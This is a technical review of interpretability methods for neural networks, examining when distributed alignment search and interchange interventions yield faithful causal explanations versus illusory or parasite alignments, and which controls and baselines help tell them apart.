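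Interchange interventions test this kind of hypothetical change, but the theorem shows that the result can still be trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, 2025) therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a complicated map, but deny that this alone makes the algorithm a good explanation of the network. Although two of them helped develop DAS, they do not add a linearity requirement to the definition.

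They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality. One unit computes *Left*. A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Another description of the circuit keeps *Left* but replaces the second unit's value with whether the two units agree. They agree exactly when *y* = *z*, so this new variable is *Right*. The change of variables is invertible, and it turns the circuit into the natural algorithm, even though no single unit computes whether *y* = *z*.

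Interventions are more complicated under the new description. To set *Left* to False while leaving *Right* alone, the experimenter must set the first unit to False and also change the second unit's rule so that it outputs True when *y* and *z* differ. Many people would say this circuit does not really run the natural algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that the circuit does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense.

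Their case for the minimal sense rests on control. On a widely held view of causation, we can use a causal explanation to work out what would happen if things were different and how to bring about a change. The map in the theorem allows this perfectly for every question that can be put in the algorithm's terms, and it lets an experimenter change one variable without disturbing the others. Geiger and colleagues even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network. They compare it with results such as Conant and Ashby's (1970), according to which a system must contain a model of anything it regulates well. People usually treat those results as discoveries about the system rather than as signs that the word "model" has lost its meaning.

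The experimenter does control the network's behavior, but the lookup table suggests that this control can be of little use. To make the network behave as if *p* had changed, the experimenter first had to run the algorithm and then choose a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer. Someone who only wanted the output "true" could have chosen the same state without referring to *p*. The map adds no knowledge of the network beyond which hidden states lead to which outputs.

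This is why the second half of the reply, about explanation, matters more in practice. Geiger and colleagues argue that if we cared only about one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs, it would be hard to ask for more than a perfect match. But we usually want to know what the network will do on untried inputs, after more training, or on a task whose boundaries are vague, and a good explanation should help us predict this.

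Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child uses the natural algorithm, replacing the faces with up and down arrows should make little difference, because the child only has to recognise whether the arrows match and the rest of the algorithm works as before. A lookup table for shapes and faces would have no entry for arrows. Similarly, a network's own processing has to set the right variable to the right value for the new input. Geiger and colleagues see little hope of this when the map relies on a form of storage foreign to how the network works.

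They see some evidence that linear maps can pass this test. For example, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables using only linear maps and then used those variables to predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as price comparisons in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. But they do not conclude that the right maps are always linear. The best restriction may vary by task and between brains and artificial networks, and it may have to allow for curved representations.

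Geiger and colleagues understate the problem in their reply when they say that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to learn the required maps, even with multi-layered reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that carries the first object forward, but reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other hierarchical equality algorithms and for indirect object identification. The difficulty of learning these maps therefore only partly protects against trivial matches.

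The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept the theorem and hold that performance on new inputs should count. They also agree that a perfect match under an arbitrary map fails to explain how a network works. They disagree mainly about whether such a match should be called an "implementation", and a researcher can leave that question open. It is harder in practice to determine which maps are native to a given network, and neither paper offers a way to do so before the search begins.

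## Is restricting the mapping to linear functions enough?

A linear map applies the same transformation to every hidden state, so it cannot work as a lookup table, which is how unrestricted maps can achieve perfect matches. But a linear map, even a rotation, can still combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with a different one that changes the output. Swapping activations along the combined direction then has the same effect as swapping a variable, even though the network never connects the two directions.

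### Waking a dormant neuron

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that has three hidden neurons and copies its input. For an input $x$, it computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first neuron holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would change the output if an experimenter set it to another value. The third carries $x$ to the output.

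Suppose the proposed algorithm has one variable, which holds the input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, replacing the variable's base value with its source value should change the output from 1 to 5.

| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
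| Coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The line in the last row runs halfway between the axes of the first two neurons. The base and source have different coordinates on it only because their first neurons differ. But moving the hidden state along the line changes both neurons equally, so the swap also changes the dormant one. For a base $x$ and a source $x'$, the result is

$$h' = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

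IIA is therefore 100 per cent on a line that excludes the only neuron carrying the signal. DAS could return this line because it is one axis of a rotated hidden state. No input produces the hidden state (3, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 5), so an abnormal hidden state alone does not distinguish the two successful swaps.

Swapping one coordinate of a rotated state transfers only half of the difference in the first neuron to the second. Half is the most such a swap can transfer between two perpendicular directions, and this happens when the swapped coordinate's axis is at 45° to both. The toy network's output weight of 2 makes up for the loss.

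### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, studying how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, because much of the mechanism was already known. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the hidden state, and others in layers 9 to 11 read that position and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but contributes almost nothing to the task.

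This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the hidden state. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the matrix's null space. The directions at right angles to it form the row space, and only changes there can affect the output.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the hidden state after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should make the model give the wrong name. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, using the difference between the two names' scores before conversion to probabilities. A reduction above 100 per cent means that, on average, the model preferred the wrong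 name after the swap.

| What the experimenter swaps | Reduction in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

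The hidden state has no null space shared by all the later components, so for the last row the researchers removed the part that does not affect where the three main name-copying heads attend.

The MLP's direction behaves like the line in the toy network. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the entire MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the hidden state keeps nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part is removed. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other (1 would mean the same direction, and random directions typically score about 0.03).

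Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences. Searching for 100-dimensional subspaces did not remove the effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the direction is weak evidence of what the MLP learned.

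They expect to find such directions wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the hidden state. The MLP also receives the message, so some pattern in its activations tracks it, even within the null space. Its output matrix can also write along the direction the later component reads. DAS can combine that pattern with activations that produce this output, whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. The hidden state at the last token is a safer place to search, because everything earlier layers have written at that position passes through it.

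The effect also occurred when GPT2-XL recalled facts. Swapping a single direction in an MLP changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated this change, and swapping the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This may explain an earlier finding that ROME, which edits a fact by making a simple change to one MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is close to an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention also depends almost entirely on the null space. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

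### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but deny that they are illusions. They suggest seeing the toy network as one that computes $x - x + x$. Its output can indeed be rewritten as

$$y = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3$$

On ordinary inputs, each of the three terms equals $x$. The suspicious line is the first term, so swapping it for $x'$ gives $x' - x + x = x'$. On this description, the line holds a real copy of the input, but another copy normally cancels its effect.

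It is hard to reject this description without saying that individual neurons are special, an assumption that distributed alignments were meant to avoid. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, noting that after a suitable rotation, the supposedly illusory line plays the role that the third neuron played before.

Wu and colleagues also object to the null-space test. Real inputs usually vary along some directions that the next computation ignores, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable will often have a null-space part. For example, the third neuron of the toy network has the axis (0, 0, 1), but the output depends only on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1). Removing the null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would classify even the third neuron as an illusion.

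That calculation assumes the vector keeps its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, the swap produces the full change to 5, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. Their broader criticism still holds, because the suspicious line has the same row-space direction once rescaled, so it also passes the test. In a network with only one output, the test cannot distinguish the two.

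Makelov and colleagues have better evidence from GPT-2, where the same test produced very different results for the MLP and the hidden state. Wu and colleagues reply that an IIA of 4.2 per cent is simply a failure to find the variable. They point out that a reduction of about 50 per cent in the model's preference for the right name can mean very little. If a swap lowers that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same.

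But GPT-2 is usually much more confident than that. It favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7 per cent of that preference would leave odds of about 6 to 1. This is a large effect for one direction in one component, even though it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects this large would be enough to change it.

The objection to the experiment on facts is more convincing. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS could succeed by finding any direction that produced the source's answer, even if it didn't work for other facts. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design. The experiment shows how easily a search can produce a chosen answer, but it is weak evidence about DAS trained on many pairs and tested on new ones.

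When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they got similar scores, with an IIA of 70 per cent in the hidden state after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. The position variable entered mainly through the layer's attention heads, whose combined output scored 48 per cent. No single head scored above zero, and the two heads identified in earlier work together scored less than 20 per cent. Both groups therefore agree that the hidden state is a better place to look for this variable than the MLP.

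They still disagree about what to call a direction like the one in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues treat heads and MLPs as meaningful units, partly because researchers have found that they perform different functions. They consider it unlikely that so many MLPs contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since random weights produce the same effect. Wu and colleagues regard any such direction as a fact about the network that a good method should find. They also found a variable spread over many heads, which shows that components do not always have a single function.

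The two sides overlap, since Geiger signed the reply and also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version's abstract blames "naïve approaches to subspace interventions". The choice of word also matters less once the researcher's question is clear. A researcher can use the MLP's direction to influence GPT-2, but it would mislead one who wants to know how the model normally finds the right name.

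### Joining two unrelated concepts

A harmful connection does not need a null space. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that correctly follows "the key" with "is" and "the keys" with "are". They then add one neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

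Suppose an experimenter swaps the coordinate along the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. If the base has "the man" and the source has "the woman", the swap can push the model from "is" to "are". The experimenter might conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, though no competent model of English does this.

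Real models don't need the extra neuron, because their hidden states usually contain directions that separate subjects by gender. A model may even use such a direction, for instance to choose between "he" and "she" later in the sentence. Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a fitted feature that joins two causally independent directions:

- a discriminating direction, along which the hidden states of two classes of input are clearly separated;
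- a steering direction, along which a large enough move determines the output.

They treat the illusion in the MLP as a special case in which the discriminating direction lies in the null space and the steering direction is dormant. In a parasite feature, the model may use both directions for different purposes, which makes the problem harder to detect from the hidden state alone. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) warn that swaps can activate hidden pathways by creating abnormal states. Swapping a parasite feature, however, may produce a hidden state that other inputs normally produce.

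The reply's argument about cancelling copies would apply here too, since we could describe the imaginary model as adding the subject's gender to the verb's number and then subtracting it again. The same description would work for any property that the hidden state happens to contain, so it does not help us find out which properties the model uses.

The weak point in the definition is the term "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues don't define formally. They think either of two conditions is usually sufficient: the concepts are unrelated in the data, as gender and verb number are in English, or moving along the discriminating direction leaves the steering direction's effect unchanged. Neither condition is necessary or always sufficient.

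### How much separation does a parasite need?

An ordinary DAS swap of one coordinate measures a difference along a direction and then moves the hidden state along the same direction. An invertible linear map allows these to be two directions, $r$ for reading and $w$ for writing:

$$h' = h_b + \big[r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big]\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1$$

Let $u$ be the discriminating direction and $v$ the steering direction. If they are perpendicular, the map can use $r = u$ and $w = u + kv$. Each unit of difference along $u$ then moves the hidden state by $k$ units along $v$. Since $k$ can be as large as necessary, the swap can amplify a small difference. The earlier example of slanted axes turned a distance of one unit into a move of ten in the same way.

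Five quantities determine whether some value of $k$ works. All of them concern the coordinates of ordinary hidden states along $u$ and $v$, measured from a suitable centre:

- $D$ is the separation threshold. One class of inputs is always above $D$ along $u$, and the other is always below $-D$.
- $S$ is the largest difference along $u$ between two inputs of the same class.
- $T$ is the steering threshold. The output is of one kind above $T$ along $v$ and of the other kind below $-T$.
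- $M$ is the largest distance from zero along $v$.
- $G$ is the smallest gap between any input's distance from zero along $v$ and the threshold $T$.

A swap between classes must move even the least favourable hidden state past the threshold, while a swap within a class must not move any hidden state across it. Both are possible if

$$\frac{M+T}{2D} < k < \frac{G}{S}$$

Sutter and colleagues prove that when the left-hand fraction is smaller than the right-hand one, an invertible linear map can make the network match the algorithm. The two directions must not lie on the same line, but they don't have to be perpendicular.

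For example, suppose one class lies between 0.55 and 0.65 along $u$, and the other between −0.65 and −0.55. All the inputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2 along $v$, and the steering threshold is 1. If we take $D = 0.5$, the lower limit on $k$ is 1.2. The upper limit is $0.8/0.1 = 8$. With $k = 3$, a swap between classes moves the hidden state at least 3.3 units along $v$, which is enough to change the output. A swap within a class moves it at most 0.3 units, which is too little to change it.

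Swapping one coordinate of a rotation would fail in this example. It can transfer at most half of the difference along $u$, or 0.65 units, and even a hidden state that starts at 0.2 would reach only 0.85. Rotations therefore need classes that are further apart. Sutter and colleagues prove a separate theorem for them, which requires

$$D > M+T \qquad\text{and}\qquad S+S_v < 2G$$

where $S_v$ is the largest difference along $v$ within a class. The construction swaps along a line halfway between the two directions, as in the toy network. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminating one, which moves the output the wrong way under the paper's own definitions, but adding them works.)

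Both theorems also require the network to already give the algorithm's answer to every input, an assumption the paper does not list. Without it, a perfect match is impossible, as with unrestricted maps. The gender example violates this assumption, because a normal model follows "the woman" with a singular verb. The proofs also assume that a hidden state between the two steering thresholds keeps its output unless it crosses one of them. The theorems show how a linear map can create a false connection, but they do not guarantee the experimental results.

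### Making gender control the verb

Sutter and colleagues' experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the hidden state, then applies an invertible 2 × 2 linear map to two of the new coordinates. The experimenter then swaps one of the two resulting coordinates. In practice, they restricted the 2 × 2 map to stretching or shrinking the plane along two perpendicular axes. This is much less freedom than the theorem for linear maps allows.

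In an experiment on Pythia-1b, researchers tried to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. All the subjects were singular, but the algorithm called for a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. They trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs, including pairs with the same gender, and tested them on 50 new pairs. The more flexible map strongly changed the model's preference in many layers. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent.

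The score was the average change in the log-odds between the two kinds of verb. In Qwen2-1.5b, another language model, the best score was 2.83 with the flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation, which means the swaps multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb by about 17 and 8, respectively. In GPT2-Medium, the rotation did at least as well as the flexible map, with a best score of 2.53 compared with 2.46.

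Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations were finding parasites in GPT2-Medium. It is hard to see what else they could have found, since the task has no faithful solution. GPT2-Medium is therefore the most worrying case for ordinary DAS, though multiplying the odds by 12 or 13 does not always change which verb the model prefers.

In another constructed task, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The adjectives should determine the answer, but the researchers trained the map to make entertainment mean "positive" and food mean "negative". Swapping in the subject type from a sentence about breakfast should then make the model label praise for a concert as negative.

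On sentences with nouns and adjectives that were not in the training set, swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37. The false connection therefore reflected something general about food and entertainment, so testing it on new words did not show that it was false. Swaps within a topic also pushed the model towards that topic's assigned sentiment, although an exact swap of the topic would have changed nothing. The researchers' training objective had rewarded this push.

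### The carried one

Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so that parasite could not mislead a researcher for long. Addition gives a more realistic case. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes a plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and uses a yes/no variable to record whether to carry a one.

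In the base sum, 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the carry variable is True and the answer is 91. In the source sum, 18 + 11, nothing is carried, so the variable is False. Replacing the base's value with the source's should remove the carried 1 but keep the base's digits, changing the answer to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99 per cent of such sums right, but searches over rotations had failed to isolate this variable.

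Sutter and colleagues trained their more flexible map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. It controlled the answer well, with the best results at layer 20. This could have meant that a slightly better map had found a variable that rotations had missed. The researchers then examined the plane that the map had found.

They mapped intervention landscapes by moving randomly chosen test prompts to points all over the plane and recording how the output changed at each point. They compared these maps with where ordinary prompts lie.

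For a real variable, the direction that distinguishes the inputs should also control the output. When the researchers trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement in Pythia, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produced plural verbs. The same direction could both distinguish the sentences and control the verb.

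The landscapes for gender and carrying looked different. Ordinary prompts formed two groups along one diagonal, in a part of the plane where the output did not change. The regions that changed the output lay on either side, along the other diagonal. In the addition task, one region raised the answer by 10 and the other lowered it by 10. Because the prompts were chosen at random, the clean regions suggest that the plane could add 10 even to an answer that already included a carried one. A yes/no variable should not do that, since setting it to True when it is already True changes nothing.

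The right angle between the diagonals is less informative than it looks, because stretching the plane can change angles. The positions of the ordinary prompts are better evidence, since no invertible map can move them into a region where the output changes.

If the model used this plane to carry ones, removing it should damage addition. Setting both of the plane's coordinates to zero lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing ten random planes instead left an average accuracy of 99.12 per cent, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model can therefore add almost as well without the plane, although the drop is more than twice that spread and may not be chance. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate for a removed component, so a small drop does not prove that the model does not use the plane.

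In the most persuasive check, the researchers kept the distinction between sums that carry and sums that don't, but trained the map to change the answer by a whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. No rule of addition makes carrying a one add 3 to the answer, so the map must be able to connect this distinction to many different effects. Its success with 10 is therefore little evidence that the model itself connects carrying to a change of 10.

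The case is still less clear than the one about gender. Carrying and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so the argument that the two directions concern unrelated concepts doesn't apply here. But the landscape, the ablation and the results with other numbers together make a parasite the most likely explanation of this alignment.

These results don't rule out a variable for carrying in Llama. Sutter and colleagues say that the model could store it in a non-linear form. The model may also not need a separate yes/no value. If it tracks the whole sum on the circles that Feucht and colleagues found, it might produce the right tens digit without recording that it carried a one.

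## Which tests tell a real alignment from a fitted one?

Training a map to make carrying add 3 to the answer gave the search a target that had to be wrong. Probing researchers have used deliberately arbitrary targets, called control tasks, since 2019. These tasks show when a search is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Three other errors each need their own test: the swaps may put the network in states it never normally reaches, the match may hold for only some inputs, or another alignment may fit just as well.

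### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines whether a probe reads a property from the hidden state or learns the task by itself. The main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 labels. The control task gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

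The table shows four probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four have nearly equal accuracy on the real task. But cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task and by 12.2 on the control. A researcher can plot both scores against the size of the map and choose a size where the real score is still high but the control score has fallen. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, while dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise it.

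*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applies control tasks to interventions. The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks. In one, the base sentence begins "The author near the senators", the source sentence begins "The authors near the senators", and swapping a single direction should change the next word from "is" to "are". The benchmark measures how much each swap raises the log-odds of the source's word. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average increase was 10.74 for DAS and 3.66 for a direction taken from a linear probe, multiplying the odds by about 46,000 and 39 respectively.

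The control task replaced the two answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". Adjusted for performance on this task, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24. DAS narrowly led in the three smallest of the nine models and trailed the probe in the other six. Much of its original advantage could therefore come from its ability to force an output.

The reversal is only limited evidence against DAS. A probe learns only which sentences belong to which class, so renaming the answers does not change the direction it finds, and it cannot fit the new words. Also, a high control score shows only that DAS could have produced the real result by fitting a direction the model does not use. The direction it found may still be the one the model uses.

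A random target can also be easier than it appears. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on part of speech. The paper traces the problem to the assumption behind control tasks that a hidden state cannot encode random labels. These labels depend only on the word, which hidden states usually record, so some of the control score comes from the hidden state rather than the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that such a control is unlike language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control, a word always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

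A control is better when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when an experimenter patches them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperform this control. To test whether an alignment relies on particular names, an experimenter could similarly shuffle labels among pairs that contain the same names.

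### Counting the bits

Minimum description length combines accuracy and effort in one number: the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies it to probes and reports that it does not need the tuning that selectivity needs. One way to calculate it is to send the labels in batches and retrain the probe after each batch. A label to which the current probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

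The same calculation would work for the labels of interchange interventions. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs with yes/no labels, and two maps start by giving the right label a probability of 0.5 and end up giving it 0.95. If the first map reaches 0.95 after 100 pairs, encoding the labels takes 100 bits for those pairs and about 67 for the other 900. If the second reaches it only after 800 pairs, encoding the labels takes about 815 bits. The number of bits distinguishes the maps even though their final accuracy is the same.

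A short description does not rule out parasite features. For example, the false link between gender and verb number took only 400 training pairs. A control with arbitrary outputs is a better test for this error.

### Random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem and proposes rerunning each analysis on networks that have learned nothing.

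For an alignment, this means giving $B$ copies of the network new random weights, repeating the whole search in each, and counting the copies that score at least as well as the trained network:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such copies}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random copy matches the trained network, the value doubles to 0.095.

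Comparing a probe with probes on randomised models is stricter than comparing it with guessing. In the paper's own test, linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for part of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers may still carry part-of-speech information, because the numbers that represent each word already contain much of it, and random layers pass it on.

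Other comparisons are easier to run, and each suits a different claim. Randomising one block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Rotating the hidden state at random tests whether individual neurons matter, but it doesn't work for a linear probe, which can learn to undo the rotation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends reporting the uncertainty in IIA. Researchers usually give IIA as a single figure, although it depends on a sample of pairs and often on a random starting point.

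A higher alignment score in a trained network than in random ones shows that training made a difference, but not that it produced the proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps scored perfectly for one algorithm in a network trained to follow a different one.

### Swaps that leave the normal range

A swap can give the right answer by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Suppose the hidden states for one class fill a disc of radius 1, and we copy the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the disc's centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps are possible for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

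They also measured the problem in practice with the earth mover's distance, the average distance you would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. Three common methods, including Boundless DAS, produced hidden states further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states are from each other.

A swap that moves activations outside their normal range is often harmless. The change may lie in a null space, where it doesn't affect the next computation, or the later layers may use only the sign of a coordinate. In the second case, if the coordinate is usually 5 when another variable is high, a swap that sets it to 1 creates a new combination, but the network behaves as before because the coordinate's sign is unchanged.

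Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it makes the network compute in a way it normally doesn't. In one of their examples, three units read a hidden state of four numbers:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs A if any unit is above 0, and B otherwise. To change the output from B to A, the experimenter adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average A state minus the average B state.

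| Hidden state | Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
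| Average of the A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Both edits give the intended answer. But the first works only through $u_3$, which is inactive in every natural state, so its success is not evidence of how the network recognises A. The second edit works through $u_1$, as one of the natural A states does.

An abnormal state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third possible answer, C, the first edited state still gave A at low values of the signal. When the signal was between 0.75 and 1, the state gave C instead, although natural inputs could not produce C at those values. Tests that never included such a context would miss this effect.

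**A training penalty.** As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search. For each swap, they collect ordinary inputs with the variable values that the algorithm should have after the swap, and average their hidden states to get a target, $h_{CL}$. The penalty is

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac12\lVert h' - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h_{CL})$$

where $h'$ is the swapped state and cos is the cosine similarity. The search then minimises the usual DAS loss plus $\varepsilon L_{CL}$. On Wu and colleagues' price task, small values of $\varepsilon$ brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

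In a small artificial network with ten classes, the researchers trained the alignment using only a version of this penalty, applied within each variable's subspace. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7 for ordinary DAS. The new alignments also worked better when fitted on one group of classes and tested on another. The distance measured in training explained about 73 per cent of the variation in this transfer, which is a good reason to report it.

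The penalty pulls swapped states towards an average of natural states, which may not itself be natural. In the last row of the table, the average of two A states gives the answer B. If months were arranged on a circle, the average of several would fall inside it. The method also needs ordinary inputs with the right combination of values, which may not exist if two variables always change together. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, and they tested the second version only on artificial data. Staying in the normal range also doesn't rule out a parasite feature.

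### Where does the alignment hold?

An IIA of 80 per cent could mean that an alignment is slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong for a fifth of the inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find an alignment with DAS or any other method.
3. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps match the algorithm. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98 per cent of the possible links exist.
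4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest fully linked group is computationally hard, so the search grows groups from the ten best-connected inputs and keeps the largest. The classifier guards against a bucket that is just a collection of swaps that happened to work.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. They started with a crude algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. At one early site, DAS found this answer with an IIA of about 0.78. The bucket there consisted mostly of inputs where "*A* and *B*" is false, so the answer is *C*, which suggests that the site holds only *C*. The score fits this explanation, because if each comparison is true half the time, a site that held only *C* would match the answer variable on 13 of 16 swaps, or 81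 per cent.

Repeating the procedure on "*A* and *B*" revealed *A* as another variable. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" rather than the equivalent "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)".

The method also works on a pretrained model. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement. Only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. The alignment worked for the first three statements and the last, but failed for the six in between. A classifier given only the position picked out new inputs on which IIA was 90 per cent. One that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98 per cent, so where the alignment works probably depends on more than position.

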